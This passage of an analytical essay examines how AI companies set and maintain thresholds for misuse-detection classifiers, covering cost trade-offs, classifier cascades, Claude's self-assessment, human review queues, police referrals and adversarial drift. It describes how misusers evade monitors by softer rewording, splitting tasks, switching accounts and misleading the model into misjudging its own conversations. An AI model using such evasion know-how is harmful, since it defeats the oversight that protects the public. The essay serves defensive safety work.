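The two-bell-curve example also shows how much it helps to estimate πR accurately. Suppose π is 1 in 100,000 and R is 10,000, so the true πR is 0.1. The table shows what happens on 10 million requests if a company uses the cost formula with a wrong value of πR. Costs are in units of one false alarm, so each miss counts as 10,000.

| πR used | Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Compared with the best |
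|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.73 | 39 | 1,000 | 393,000 | 3.1 times |
| 0.01 | 3.15 | 20 | 8,000 | 206,000 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 (correct) | 2.58 | 8 | 50,000 | 127,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 228,000 | 250,000 | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.5 | 772,000 | 777,000 | 6.1 times |

Underestimating πR tenfold raises the expected cost by about 60%, and overestimating it tenfold nearly doubles it. A twofold error in either direction adds only about 7%. Even with a hundredfold error, the monitor is better than no monitor, which would cost a million. So the company needs to know the order of magnitude of πR, but whether R is 10,000 or 15,000 makes little difference.

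Improving the classifier can matter more than estimating the costs and base rate accurately. If the means of the two bell curves were 5 apart instead of 4, recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate would rise from 82% to 97%, and the lowest possible cost would fall from 127,000 to 36,000. Even with a tenfold error in πR, the better classifier would cost between 60,000 and 68,000, about half as much as the original with its best threshold. In the Gemini experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose every threshold by the same method, and the type of probe still made a similar difference. A typical training run of the best type had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the simplest linear probe.

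A company that wants most of its flags to be correct has even more reason to improve the classifier. By the formula in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, recall must be about 100,000 times the false-positive rate for half of all flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The original classifier in the example reaches that ratio only at a threshold of 4.53, which catches 30% of harmful requests and implies an R of about 4. A classifier with the means 5 apart would catch 75% at the same precision.

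Precise inputs matter much more when the classifier is weak. With the means only 2 apart, the best threshold lowers the cost from 1 million with no monitor to 717,000. A tenfold overestimate of πR raises it to 1.75 million, so the company would do better to turn the monitor off. Drummond and Holte show in *Severe Class Imbalance* that, for normally distributed data, as one class becomes rarer, even the best possible classifier eventually saves almost nothing over always choosing the common class. For misuse monitoring, this applies when harmful requests are rare and R is moderate. If R is high enough to keep πR near 0.1, a good classifier remains valuable however rare harmful requests are.

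Developers often have to compare classifiers before anyone has settled on R. Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the regret over a plausible range of costs. The Brier score, a common measure of how close predicted probabilities are to actual outcomes, equals the average cost when every probability threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Thresholds below 1%, which are the relevant ones when R is above about 100, then get only 1% of the weight, so Flores and colleagues limit the average to a chosen interval. A company that expects R to be between 100 and 10,000 could compare its classifiers on thresholds from 0.01% to 1%.

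## Deciding what a flag leads to

A flag can lead to anything from an automatic check that the user never notices to an arrest. Anthropic's usage policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, allows the company to slow, suspend or end a user's access and to block or change the model's answers. The harm a false alarm does to an innocent person ranges from almost none to severe, depending on the action, so a company needs a separate threshold for each one.

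### A threshold for each step

Suppose a company is choosing between a milder action and a stronger one. The stronger action costs a harmless user an extra amount c, and it prevents an extra amount b of harm if the request is harmful. With a probability p of harm, the stronger action is worth taking when

p × b ≥ (1 − p) × c.

This is the usual rule, 1/(1 + R), with R equal to b/c for that step alone. The table applies it to requests for help with a cyberattack, and all the figures are assumed. A check prevents no harm by itself, so its benefit is the benefit of the action it makes possible.

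| Step | Cost if harmless | Harm prevented if harmful | R | Act if the chance of harm is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer automated check | $0.002 | $20,000 | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | $0.50 | $15,000 | 30,000 | 0.003% |
| Blocking instead of rerouting | $1 more | $5,000 more | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Human review | $10 | $10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Banning the user | $500 | $10,000 | 20 | 5% |
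| Reporting the user to the police | $100,000 | $50,000 | 0.5 | 67% |

In the last two rows, the probability is that the person is misusing the system, judged after a reviewer has read the conversation. The first four decisions could all use the classifier's score. In the two-bell-curve example with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about 2 million of 10 million harmless requests would get the closer check. About 107,000 would go to the weaker model or a later step, 30,000 would be blocked, and 8,100 would reach a reviewer.

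With the 5% threshold for a ban, 20 of every 21 people banned right at the threshold would be innocent. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think that a wrongful ban costs much more than $500, or that fairness limits the share of innocent people who may be banned, whatever the costs.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from an AI safety research group, likewise uses different thresholds for different actions. It suggests that a company that can afford human audits of only the most suspicious 0.2% of queries could still refuse or reroute the top 2%. The drawback is that a misuser who is refused knows to try again with different wording. The company would ban users or refer them to the FBI only after a person had found evidence of misuse.

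### Fable 5's weaker substitute

Claude Fable 5 sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user who triggers a false alarm still gets an answer. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Three Stakeholders, One Safeguard Update* (2026), Anthropic's early data showed this fallback occurring in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags as well as false alarms. The rate per request is lower because a session contains many requests. If each session had 50 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of requests.

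Developers objected that this average can hide a much higher rate in their own work. Anthropic's estimates for a separate safeguard, which limited help with developing advanced AI models, show how this can happen. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the company as expecting that safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect around 30% or more of their traffic, but the share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users.

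Anthropic at first hid this safeguard from users. Since 11 June 2026, flagged requests have gone visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers' software receives a code giving the reason. As Tech Jack Solutions points out, the classifier and its threshold stayed the same. False alarms now do less harm, because a developer who knows about the switch can record it or use another tool. But a misuser also learns that the request was flagged, which makes a correct flag less useful.

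Rerouting makes sense only if the substitute model is much less helpful to misusers. Suppose Opus 4.8 were almost as good at cyberattacks as Fable 5, so that rerouting prevented $300 of harm instead of $15,000. Rerouting would then be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were at least 0.17%. Blocking prevents $20,000 of harm at a cost of $1.50, so it would be worthwhile at just 0.0075%, and the company should block and never reroute.

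### A cheap screen before a costly check

The closer automated check has by far the lowest threshold in the table because it costs a fraction of a cent. This is the reasoning behind a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate but more expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues built two such systems to protect Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

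In their first cascade, a small language model screened every exchange. Its threshold was loose enough to flag the vast majority of the harmful exchanges that Anthropic's testers had collected, and it passed about 10% of traffic to a second model that cost about three times as much to run. They set the second model's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when it worked alone.

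If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about a third of a unit. The cascade uses 0.33 + 10% × 1, or about 0.43 units per exchange, and screening accounts for 77% of that. In the final system, a probe does the screening with almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure. The system marked 0.05% of production traffic for refusal, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe passed on would have continued normally.

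| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. In the table, their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, which suggests that most of the drop came before the cascades. The final system refuses more than the first cascade did.

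The evidence that it is also harder to defeat is weak. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the first cascade. If the two systems were equally strong, testers would still have about a 48% chance of finding no more than one weakness in the final test. The evidence that it uses less computation is much stronger.

### Why the second stage can't multiply the gains

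A first stage also raises the proportion of harmful requests among those the second stage receives. In the example of 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, suppose the first stage passes on 95% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The second stage then receives 95 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones, so the base rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,500.

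Suppose also that the second stage is the classifier from that example, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the two stages' errors are independent, the cascade flags about 86 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 8%, compared with 0.9% for the classifier alone. The cascade misses about four more harmful requests than the classifier alone but avoids nine tenths of the false alarms.

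The two stages' errors are unlikely to be independent, because almost any classifier would rate a harmless question about toxins as suspicious. At the other extreme, all 10,000 harmless requests that the second stage would wrongly flag might be among the million that the first stage sends to it. The cascade would then reduce computing costs but leave precision at 0.9%.

The results in Cunningham and colleagues' table seem closer to this second case. Their single classifier and the second stage of their first cascade were both set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. If the two stages' errors were independent, passing only a tenth of traffic to the second stage should have removed most of the false alarms, but refusals fell only from 0.038% to 0.036%. The comparison is rough, because the two classifiers came from different base models and some of the refusals were presumably correct.

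A company should therefore set the second threshold using requests that the first classifier has flagged. If it assumed the two classifiers were independent, it would treat a high score from the second as new evidence, when that score may only reflect the same features that led the first to flag the request.

The final system benefits from combining two different kinds of classifier. It averages the probe's score with the language model's, giving the probe a weight of 55%. On test attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the language model's than two language models' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a language model stopped more attacks than combining two language models. The weights in these comparisons were chosen using the same data that measured success, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. Karne found almost no benefit from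 pairing monitors, but in that experiment either monitor could raise a flag by itself, whereas averaging also uses scores that fall just short of the threshold.

### What reviewers can read

Flags awaiting human review form a queue. Suppose a team can read 1,000 flags a day and flags arrive at random times. By a standard queueing formula, the average time in days from flag to decision is 1 divided by the team's spare capacity in flags per day. That is about 14 minutes at 900 flags a day and 2.4 hours at 990. At 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 a day, and after a month a new flag waits three days.

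Review capacity often sets the threshold, as it does for banks that check a hundred cards a day. In the two-bell-curve example, the costs in the first table justify reviewing requests that score 3.15 or more, which would be about 8,200 of 10 million requests a day. A team that can read only 1,000 a day has to raise the threshold to 3.73, where catching one more harmful request takes about 100 more reviews. At $10 each, those reviews would cost $1,000 and prevent $10,000 of harm, so the company should hire more reviewers.

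Axelsson worried that people who see mostly false alarms will start to ignore real ones, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now provide some related evidence. By default, the tool asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. Trained reviewers may also stay alert for longer than programmers who want to finish their own work.

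If fatigue is real, lowering the threshold can reduce the number of harmful requests that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of harmful requests when they read 1,000 flags a day, but only 60% when they read 8,200. At a threshold of 3.73, the flags include about 60 harmful requests and the reviewers recognise 57. At 3.15, the flags include 80 but the reviewers recognise only 48.

Fatigue also makes each false alarm more expensive as the number of false alarms grows. In this example, every extra 1,000 flags lowers recognition by about 5 percentage points. With 60 to 80 harmful requests in the queue, reviewers miss three or four more of them. At $10,000 each, these misses add about $30 to $40 to the cost of every false alarm, on top of the $10 for reading it.

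### A model that assesses its own conversations

A company can make better use of its reviewers by giving them the most serious cases first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude itself to do this. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it concerns and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The method adds little computation because the system has already stored the results of processing the conversation, so Claude only has to read the instruction and write a few words.

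On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms, far too many to send every flag to a person, so reviewers would have to rely mostly on the priority score to choose what to read.

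The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, not recall. If that classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78% of those, the recall of self-assessment is between 62% (if it catches none of the rest) and 82% (if it catches all of the rest). Anthropic has used self-assessment since June, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

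O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt which misleads Claude into answering may also mislead it when it judges the answer. A separate moderation model understands less of the context, but the user has not been trying to persuade it. O'Shei expects companies to use self-assessment for subtle misuse spread over several messages, together with fixed controls that the model's reasoning can't override.

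Karne found that monitors mostly caught requests that the model had already refused. The record of whether Claude refused could help with this problem, because a company could set a lower threshold for reviewing conversations in which Claude answered than for those in which it refused.

### Requests and accounts

A monitor has more chances to catch a person who makes repeated attempts. If recall is only 30% but flags are independent, the chance of catching someone at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Redwood Research considers a more extreme case, in which a would-be bioterrorist needs 100 answers and the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each request. The chance of at least one catch is then 99.4%.

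By the same arithmetic, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag if the false-positive rate is 0.1%. Acting against accounts after a single flag would affect most harmless users this active. The company can instead require several flags before acting, as the table shows.

| Flags required | Harmless users reached, after 1,000 requests | Offenders caught, after 10 attempts |
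|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 8% | 62% |
| 4 | 2% | 35% |

With 100 repeat offenders among a million users, requiring three flags would pick out 62 offenders and about 80,000 harmless users. That might be good enough to choose accounts for a closer automated check, but not for bans. A fixed count also treats heavy users unfairly. Someone who sends 10,000 harmless requests is almost certain to collect three flags, so the company should compare each user's flags with the number expected from that much use.

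Real flags are not independent, which greatly changes how many users get flagged. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of requests from half of all offenders and none from the other half, because the two groups phrase their requests differently. Average recall is still 30%, but after ten attempts the monitor has caught only half of the offenders, instead of the 97% expected if flags were independent. False alarms cluster too. If 1% of users work in a field where a tenth of their requests trigger a flag, and nobody else triggers one, the false-positive rate is still 0.1%. Only 1% of users then get a flag, instead of 63%, but each of them gets about 100.

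Redwood Research also assumes that reviewers act before the hundredth answer and that few people try. If 200 people tried, there would be a 70% chance that at least one got all 100 answers without a flag. Redwood Research proposes that a company with more than three open FBI investigations into bioweapon attempts should close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

A ban also prevents little if the person can open another account. Redwood Research suggests checking the identity of anyone who wants access to a powerful biology model, for example by asking for a passport. Banks call this "know your customer".

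### Harm that builds up over many messages

Some misuse becomes visible only when a monitor reads many messages together, so the timing of a flag matters as well as whether to raise it. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window for an AI agent's task, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the harmful goal. In their main example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would be too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and one at message 71 would be too late.

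Lowering the threshold can only move the first flag earlier. This makes some late flags timely but some timely flags early, so a lower threshold can make the monitor worse even on harmful tasks. An early flag may still be useful, but a reviewer who opens the conversation will find nothing wrong and may dismiss the flag.

Pramod and colleagues' better monitors separated harmful from harmless tasks well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for projects that a user had split into innocent-looking parts. But every monitor they tested was poor at raising its first flag within the window for these projects. The windows were also short, with a median of 10 messages for split-up projects and 2 when text from outside had redirected the agent. An agent can get through 10 messages in minutes, so a human reviewer will usually be too late to stop the task. Stopping it requires an automatic action, while human review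 is better suited to deciding what happens to the account.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's system for monitoring data in a business customer's own storage, entered public testing in November 2026. It looks for patterns across the customer's requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the system detects a suspected threat, it produces a case file, without prompts or answers, for the customer's own security team.

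Sending the flag to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) mentions misuse that involved login details stolen from businesses, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A security team that learns of this can cancel the login immediately. If the organisation itself is misusing the model, the flag goes to the people responsible for the misuse.

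### When to call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that human reviewers then considered whether to refer the case to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so the company banned the account but did not report it. In February 2026 the account's owner, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban and that OpenAI did not detect it.

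Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered alerting the police at the time. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to tell the police. OpenAI denies the allegations. British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities, as *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reported in September.

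The cost rule gives a much lower threshold for threats of mass violence than the 67% in the table for cyberattacks. Suppose reporting someone who is really planning such an attack has a 10% chance of preventing eight deaths. At $10 million per death, the report is worth $8 million. If a mistaken report costs $100,000 in distress, legal fees and police time, R is 80 and the threshold is about 1.2%. The "credible and imminent" standard sounds much stricter than that.

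Even so, a threshold of 1.2% would not justify reporting everyone banned for violent content. If a company bans 10,000 such users a year and one of them goes on to attack, the average chance is 0.01%. Reporting them all would cost $1 billion at these figures and prevent $8 million of expected harm. To justify a report, the conversation would have to make an attack about 120 times as likely as it is for the average banned user. The deaths in Tumbler Ridge don't show whether it did, because any threshold that spares most harmless people will sometimes miss an attacker. Judging OpenAI's threshold would require knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

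Anthropic's two known reports of 2026 raise the opposite concern. In September a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that automated monitoring picked up the messages and a human team passed them to the police, who arrested her at home. She later said she used AI like a diary. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she faces a second-degree felony charge.

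The other case was in August, when a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, citing the San Francisco Standard). He later said he was joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him.

Nobody can be sure whether either report was a false alarm. A threat can be a crime even if the person never meant to carry it out, so a conviction would not show that the report prevented violence. Lawsuits over missed cases give AI companies a reason to report more, just as fines do for banks. A bank's report usually goes into a database, but these two went straight to the local police, and a mistaken report to the police can bring armed officers to an innocent person's door.

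Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold, but doesn't argue that it should have kept quiet in either case. OpenAI has at least stated its standard in words. Speed matters as much as the threshold when the danger is immediate. In the San Francisco case, the user wrote the threat on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic told the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. If he had meant to act that weekend, the report would have come too late.

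## Keeping the threshold right as traffic and attackers change

A threshold is right only for the traffic and costs a company used to set it. Four things can change afterwards, and each needs a different response.

| What changes | Response | Best signal when labels are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| The share of requests that are harmful | Convert the probabilities to the new base rate | The number of very high scores changes while the middle of the distribution stays put |
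| The harmless requests | Recalibrate the scores | The middle of the distribution moves, or the mix of languages, lengths or products changes |
| The way harmful requests look | Retrain the classifier | Testers' new attacks get through, or misuse comes to light that the monitor missed |
| The costs | Recompute R | Nothing in the scores, only events such as a new model or a new law |

### Four changes and four responses

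If harmful requests become ten times as common and nothing else changes, Elkan's conversion multiplies the odds of harm by about ten at every score. The threshold on the probability stays the same, and the threshold on the raw score falls by 0.58 in the two-bell-curve example. The increase in harmful requests is easy to spot among the highest scores. With 100 harmful requests among 10 million, about 19 requests score 5 or more. With 1,000 harmful requests, about 162 do, and one person can read them all in an afternoon to check whether they are harmful.

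A change in harmless traffic can multiply false alarms even if nobody is misusing the system. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, then ran them on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations, filtered in the same way. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. On 10 million requests, that would mean 200,000 to 360,000 flags instead of 100,000. Thresholds set to flag 1% of LMSYS prompts, by contrast, flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. The LMSYS prompts were more often in English (79% against 46%), and 28% of them contained markers where someone had removed personal data, but the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Some of the extra flags may have been correct, because Karne's filter for harmful content removed only conversations already marked as toxic.

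Raising the threshold until the monitor flags 1% again lets more harmful requests through. When Karne did this, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, up from 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 330, up from 245. The cost rule gives a smaller increase. Suppose the mean harmless score in the two-bell-curve example rises from 0 to 0.3, with πR at 0.1. Keeping the false-positive rate at 0.5% would require raising the threshold by 0.3, but the best threshold rises by only 0.2, which leaves the false-positive rate at about 0.7%.

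Product changes can have the same effect as new users. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, and that one common design raised too many false alarms on them. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so they redesigned the probe. A company that starts letting users paste in a whole codebase should therefore expect its old false-positive rate to be wrong immediately.

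When harmful requests change their appearance, resetting the threshold recovers very little of the lost performance. Suppose misusers learn to phrase their requests so that the mean harmful score falls from 4 to 2, with π at 1 in 100,000 and R at 10,000. If the threshold stays at 2.58, the total loss from misses and false alarms on 10 million requests, measured in false alarms, rises from 127,000 to 768,000. Lowering the threshold to 2.15, the new optimum, reduces the loss only to 717,000. If R were 100, the best threshold would instead rise, from 3.73 to 4.45, and the monitor would flag almost nothing.

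Karne's results for real monitors are similar. Loosening Qwen3Guard's threshold until it flagged 10% of harmless prompts raised its recall to 68% on indirect requests that Gemma answered. Retraining raised it to 89%, with only 1% of harmless prompts flagged.

Retraining has side effects, though. The retrained monitor wrongly flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4%. When Karne added 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the false alarm rate fell by only about one percentage point, while recall on attacks that use persuasion fell from 36% to under 4%. Retraining also changes what a classifier's scores mean, so the old threshold no longer applies. Karne set a new one after every round of training.

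When costs change, only R has to be updated, which requires no new traffic data. Small revisions aren't worth making, because a twofold error in πR barely raises the total cost.

### Fewer flags can mean less misuse or better disguise

A fall in misuse and better disguise by misusers are the hardest changes to tell apart, because both reduce the number of high scores. If misuse has really become rarer, the company can raise its threshold and spare some harmless users, but if misusers have learned to avoid the classifier, a higher threshold will miss even more of them.

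A fixed set of test attacks shows only whether somebody has altered or broken the classifier. It can't show whether attackers have learned to disguise their requests, because the test attacks stay the same while real ones change. New attacks that testers write each month to get past the classifier are more informative. So is a second classifier of a different kind, if someone reads the requests on which the two disagree. A company can also follow accounts that it has flagged before. If their users keep asking about the same subject in softer words and the flags stop, they are more likely to be disguising harmful requests than to have stopped making them.

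Without the customer complaints that eventually correct a bank's labels, AI companies depend more on testers and on reports from outside.

### Why the base rate depends on the threshold

The chance of being caught can affect whether people attempt misuse, so detection can change the base rate π, which the cost rule takes as given. The base rate also depends on who may open an account, what the model can do and which other models are available.

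Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, compared two ways of setting up fraud-detection software. Decision theory, which supplies the cost rule, takes the probability of fraud as given, while game theory assumes that fraudsters adjust to what the firm does. They found that firms usually have lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often makes the software too strict or too lax. They had reached the same conclusion about detecting computer break-ins in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003).

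However, decision theory does as well as game theory, or better, when the firm and the user choose at the same time and the two methods give similar settings. It is also easier to use, since it needs only an estimate of how common fraud is, whereas game theory requires knowing what each user gains from fraud and loses when caught. This advantage is smaller for AI misuse, because the rate of misuse is so hard to measure.

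van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, replied that decision theory copes well when one side moves first and the other side sees the move. The firm only has to replace its fixed probability of fraud with a prediction of how users will respond to each setting. They agreed that simultaneous choices are different, and illustrated this with a standard inspection game between a firm and a worker.

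Suppose a firm pays a worker 100, the worker values the effort of working at 30, and each inspection costs the firm 10. A worker caught shirking gets no pay. If the firm never inspected, the worker would always shirk. If it always inspected, the worker would never shirk, so inspecting would be a waste. The only stable outcome is for both to randomise. The firm inspects 30% of the time, which makes working and shirking equally attractive to the worker. The worker shirks 10% of the time, which makes an inspection just worth its cost. If inspections cost 20 instead, the worker would shirk 20% of the time. The base rate of shirking therefore depends on the cost of inspections, even though the worker's preferences haven't changed.

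The firm does better if it can publicly commit to inspecting slightly more than 30% of the time, because the worker then always works.

### An inspection game with an alert threshold

The same reasoning applies to a monitor. In Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's model, a user gains μ from fraud and pays a penalty β if caught, so fraud is profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below μ/β. If the firm investigates every flagged case and no others, the chance of being caught equals the recall.

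This comparison uses the two-bell-curve example with R at 100 and 10 million harmless requests. It assumes that 100 people know the recall and would each send one harmful request if they expected to gain from it. The standard rule, using a base rate of 1 in 100,000, sets the threshold at 3.73, where recall is 61%. The table compares this with the highest threshold that would deter all 100 people. It totals the errors in units of false alarms, with each miss counting as 100.

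| Recall needed to deter (μ/β) | Cost under the standard rule | Threshold that deters | Cost at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 970 (nobody tries) | 4.00 | 320 |
| 70% | 4,900 (everybody tries) | 3.48 | 2,550 |
| 90% | 4,900 (everybody tries) | 2.72 | 33,000 |

In the first row, the standard rule flags too much, because a recall of 50% would have deterred everyone with a third of the false alarms. In the second row, it flags too little, because a slightly lower threshold would stop all the attempts and halve the cost. In the last row, deterrence costs too much, and the standard rule gives the best threshold. With these figures, flagging more than the standard rule does is worthwhile if the recall needed to deter people is between 61% and about 76%.

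Updating the base rate mechanically can make the error worse. Suppose a company in the second row lowers its threshold to 3.48 and the attempts stop. Its next estimate of π will be close to zero, so the formula will give a higher threshold, and if the company adopts it, the misusers will come back. A company that sees harmful requests become rarer should try to find out whether its threshold was the reason before raising it.

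van Binsbergen and Marx also corrected a step in the original argument. Among thresholds that strictly deter fraud, there is no best one, because the firm could always raise it a little further and save some false alarms. The solution lies exactly at the point where fraud and honesty pay the same, and users there choose honesty. A real company would want some margin, since it can't know μ/β precisely and misusers can't know the recall. Gao, Zhong and Mei (2013), in *A game-theory approach to configuration of detection software with decision errors*, extended the model to firms and users who make mistakes of this kind.

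Real misusers also differ from one another, so attempts should fall gradually as recall rises. If the number of attempts is proportional to the chance of getting through, each additional catch is worth twice what the standard rule counts, because lowering the threshold enough to make that catch also discourages someone else. Doubling R to account for this lowers the threshold in the example by only 0.17. The standard rule is therefore a reasonable approximation when the response is gradual, and fails mainly when many people would give up at about the same recall.

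Blocking a request does little to deter anyone, because a user whose request fails has lost only a few seconds. The penalty only cancels the gain, so μ/β is 1 and only perfect recall would deter. Raising β requires a worse consequence for being flagged, such as a ban the person can't escape by opening another account.

### When misusers go elsewhere

Bank fraud often moves when one route becomes harder. After British banks introduced cards with chips and PINs in the mid-2000s, fraud in British shops fell, while fraud by phone and online, where the chip isn't read, increased. But online shopping was growing quickly and would probably have brought more fraud anyway. Scams through cryptocurrency exchanges increased after the 2024 reimbursement rule, but this is also weak evidence that fraud moved, because the increase began before the rule.

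AI users can move even more easily, because they can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody monitors it. The engineer who finished his security fix with GLM 5.3 had a legitimate purpose, but someone with a harmful one could do the same. Nobody knows how many do, because a company can't observe what people do after they leave.

A bank saves as much money when a thief moves to another bank as when the thief gives up. An AI company that wants to prevent harm gains much less when a misuser moves to another model. If the misuser can get 80% of the help from an open-weight model, a correct flag prevents only a fifth of the harm it would prevent with no alternative available. R also falls to a fifth of its value, and the best threshold in the example rises by 0.4. When the misuser leaves, the company also loses the chance to notice, ban or report them.

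This argument is weaker for capabilities that only the newest models have. A misuser who leaves has to make do with less help, so pushing them out prevents harm, at least until other models catch up, which may not take long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). R for a given capability should therefore jump when the first model has it and decline as others follow.

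### When no threshold is good enough

The cost rule finds the best threshold for a model that is already available to the public. To decide whether that threshold is good enough to justify releasing the model at all, the company has to compare the remaining cost with the benefit of release.

Suppose a false alarm costs $1 and general release is worth $300,000 per 10 million requests, or 3 cents a request. With R at 10,000 and 100 harmful requests, the best threshold in the two-bell-curve example leaves a cost of $127,000, so release is worthwhile. If a new model gives attackers ten times as much help, raising R to 100,000, the best threshold falls to 2.00 and the remaining cost rises to about $455,000. The company would then lose money by releasing the model at any threshold.

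It then has three options, and in the example each works through a different part of the calculation:

- A better classifier, with the two means 5 apart instead of 4, reduces the remaining cost to about $124,000, which makes delaying the release until the classifier improves a sensible choice.
- Restricting access to a group in which harmful requests are a hundred times rarer reduces the cost to about $28,000 for the same amount of traffic, although a small group would also bring in less.
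- Verifying users' identities raises the penalty for getting caught, and may lower the base rate too.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave only a consortium of technology companies access to the model. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's plan to launch new safeguards first with an upcoming Opus model that did not pose the same level of risk. By the cost rule, this is a good way to learn, because a badly set threshold does less damage when R is low. The lessons may not carry over completely to a more capable model, which is likely to attract different users, both harmless and harmful. Willison thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

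The restriction did not last long. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic said it tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The less restricted Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

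Restricting a release doesn't reduce the base rate to zero. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, with no biology classifier blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

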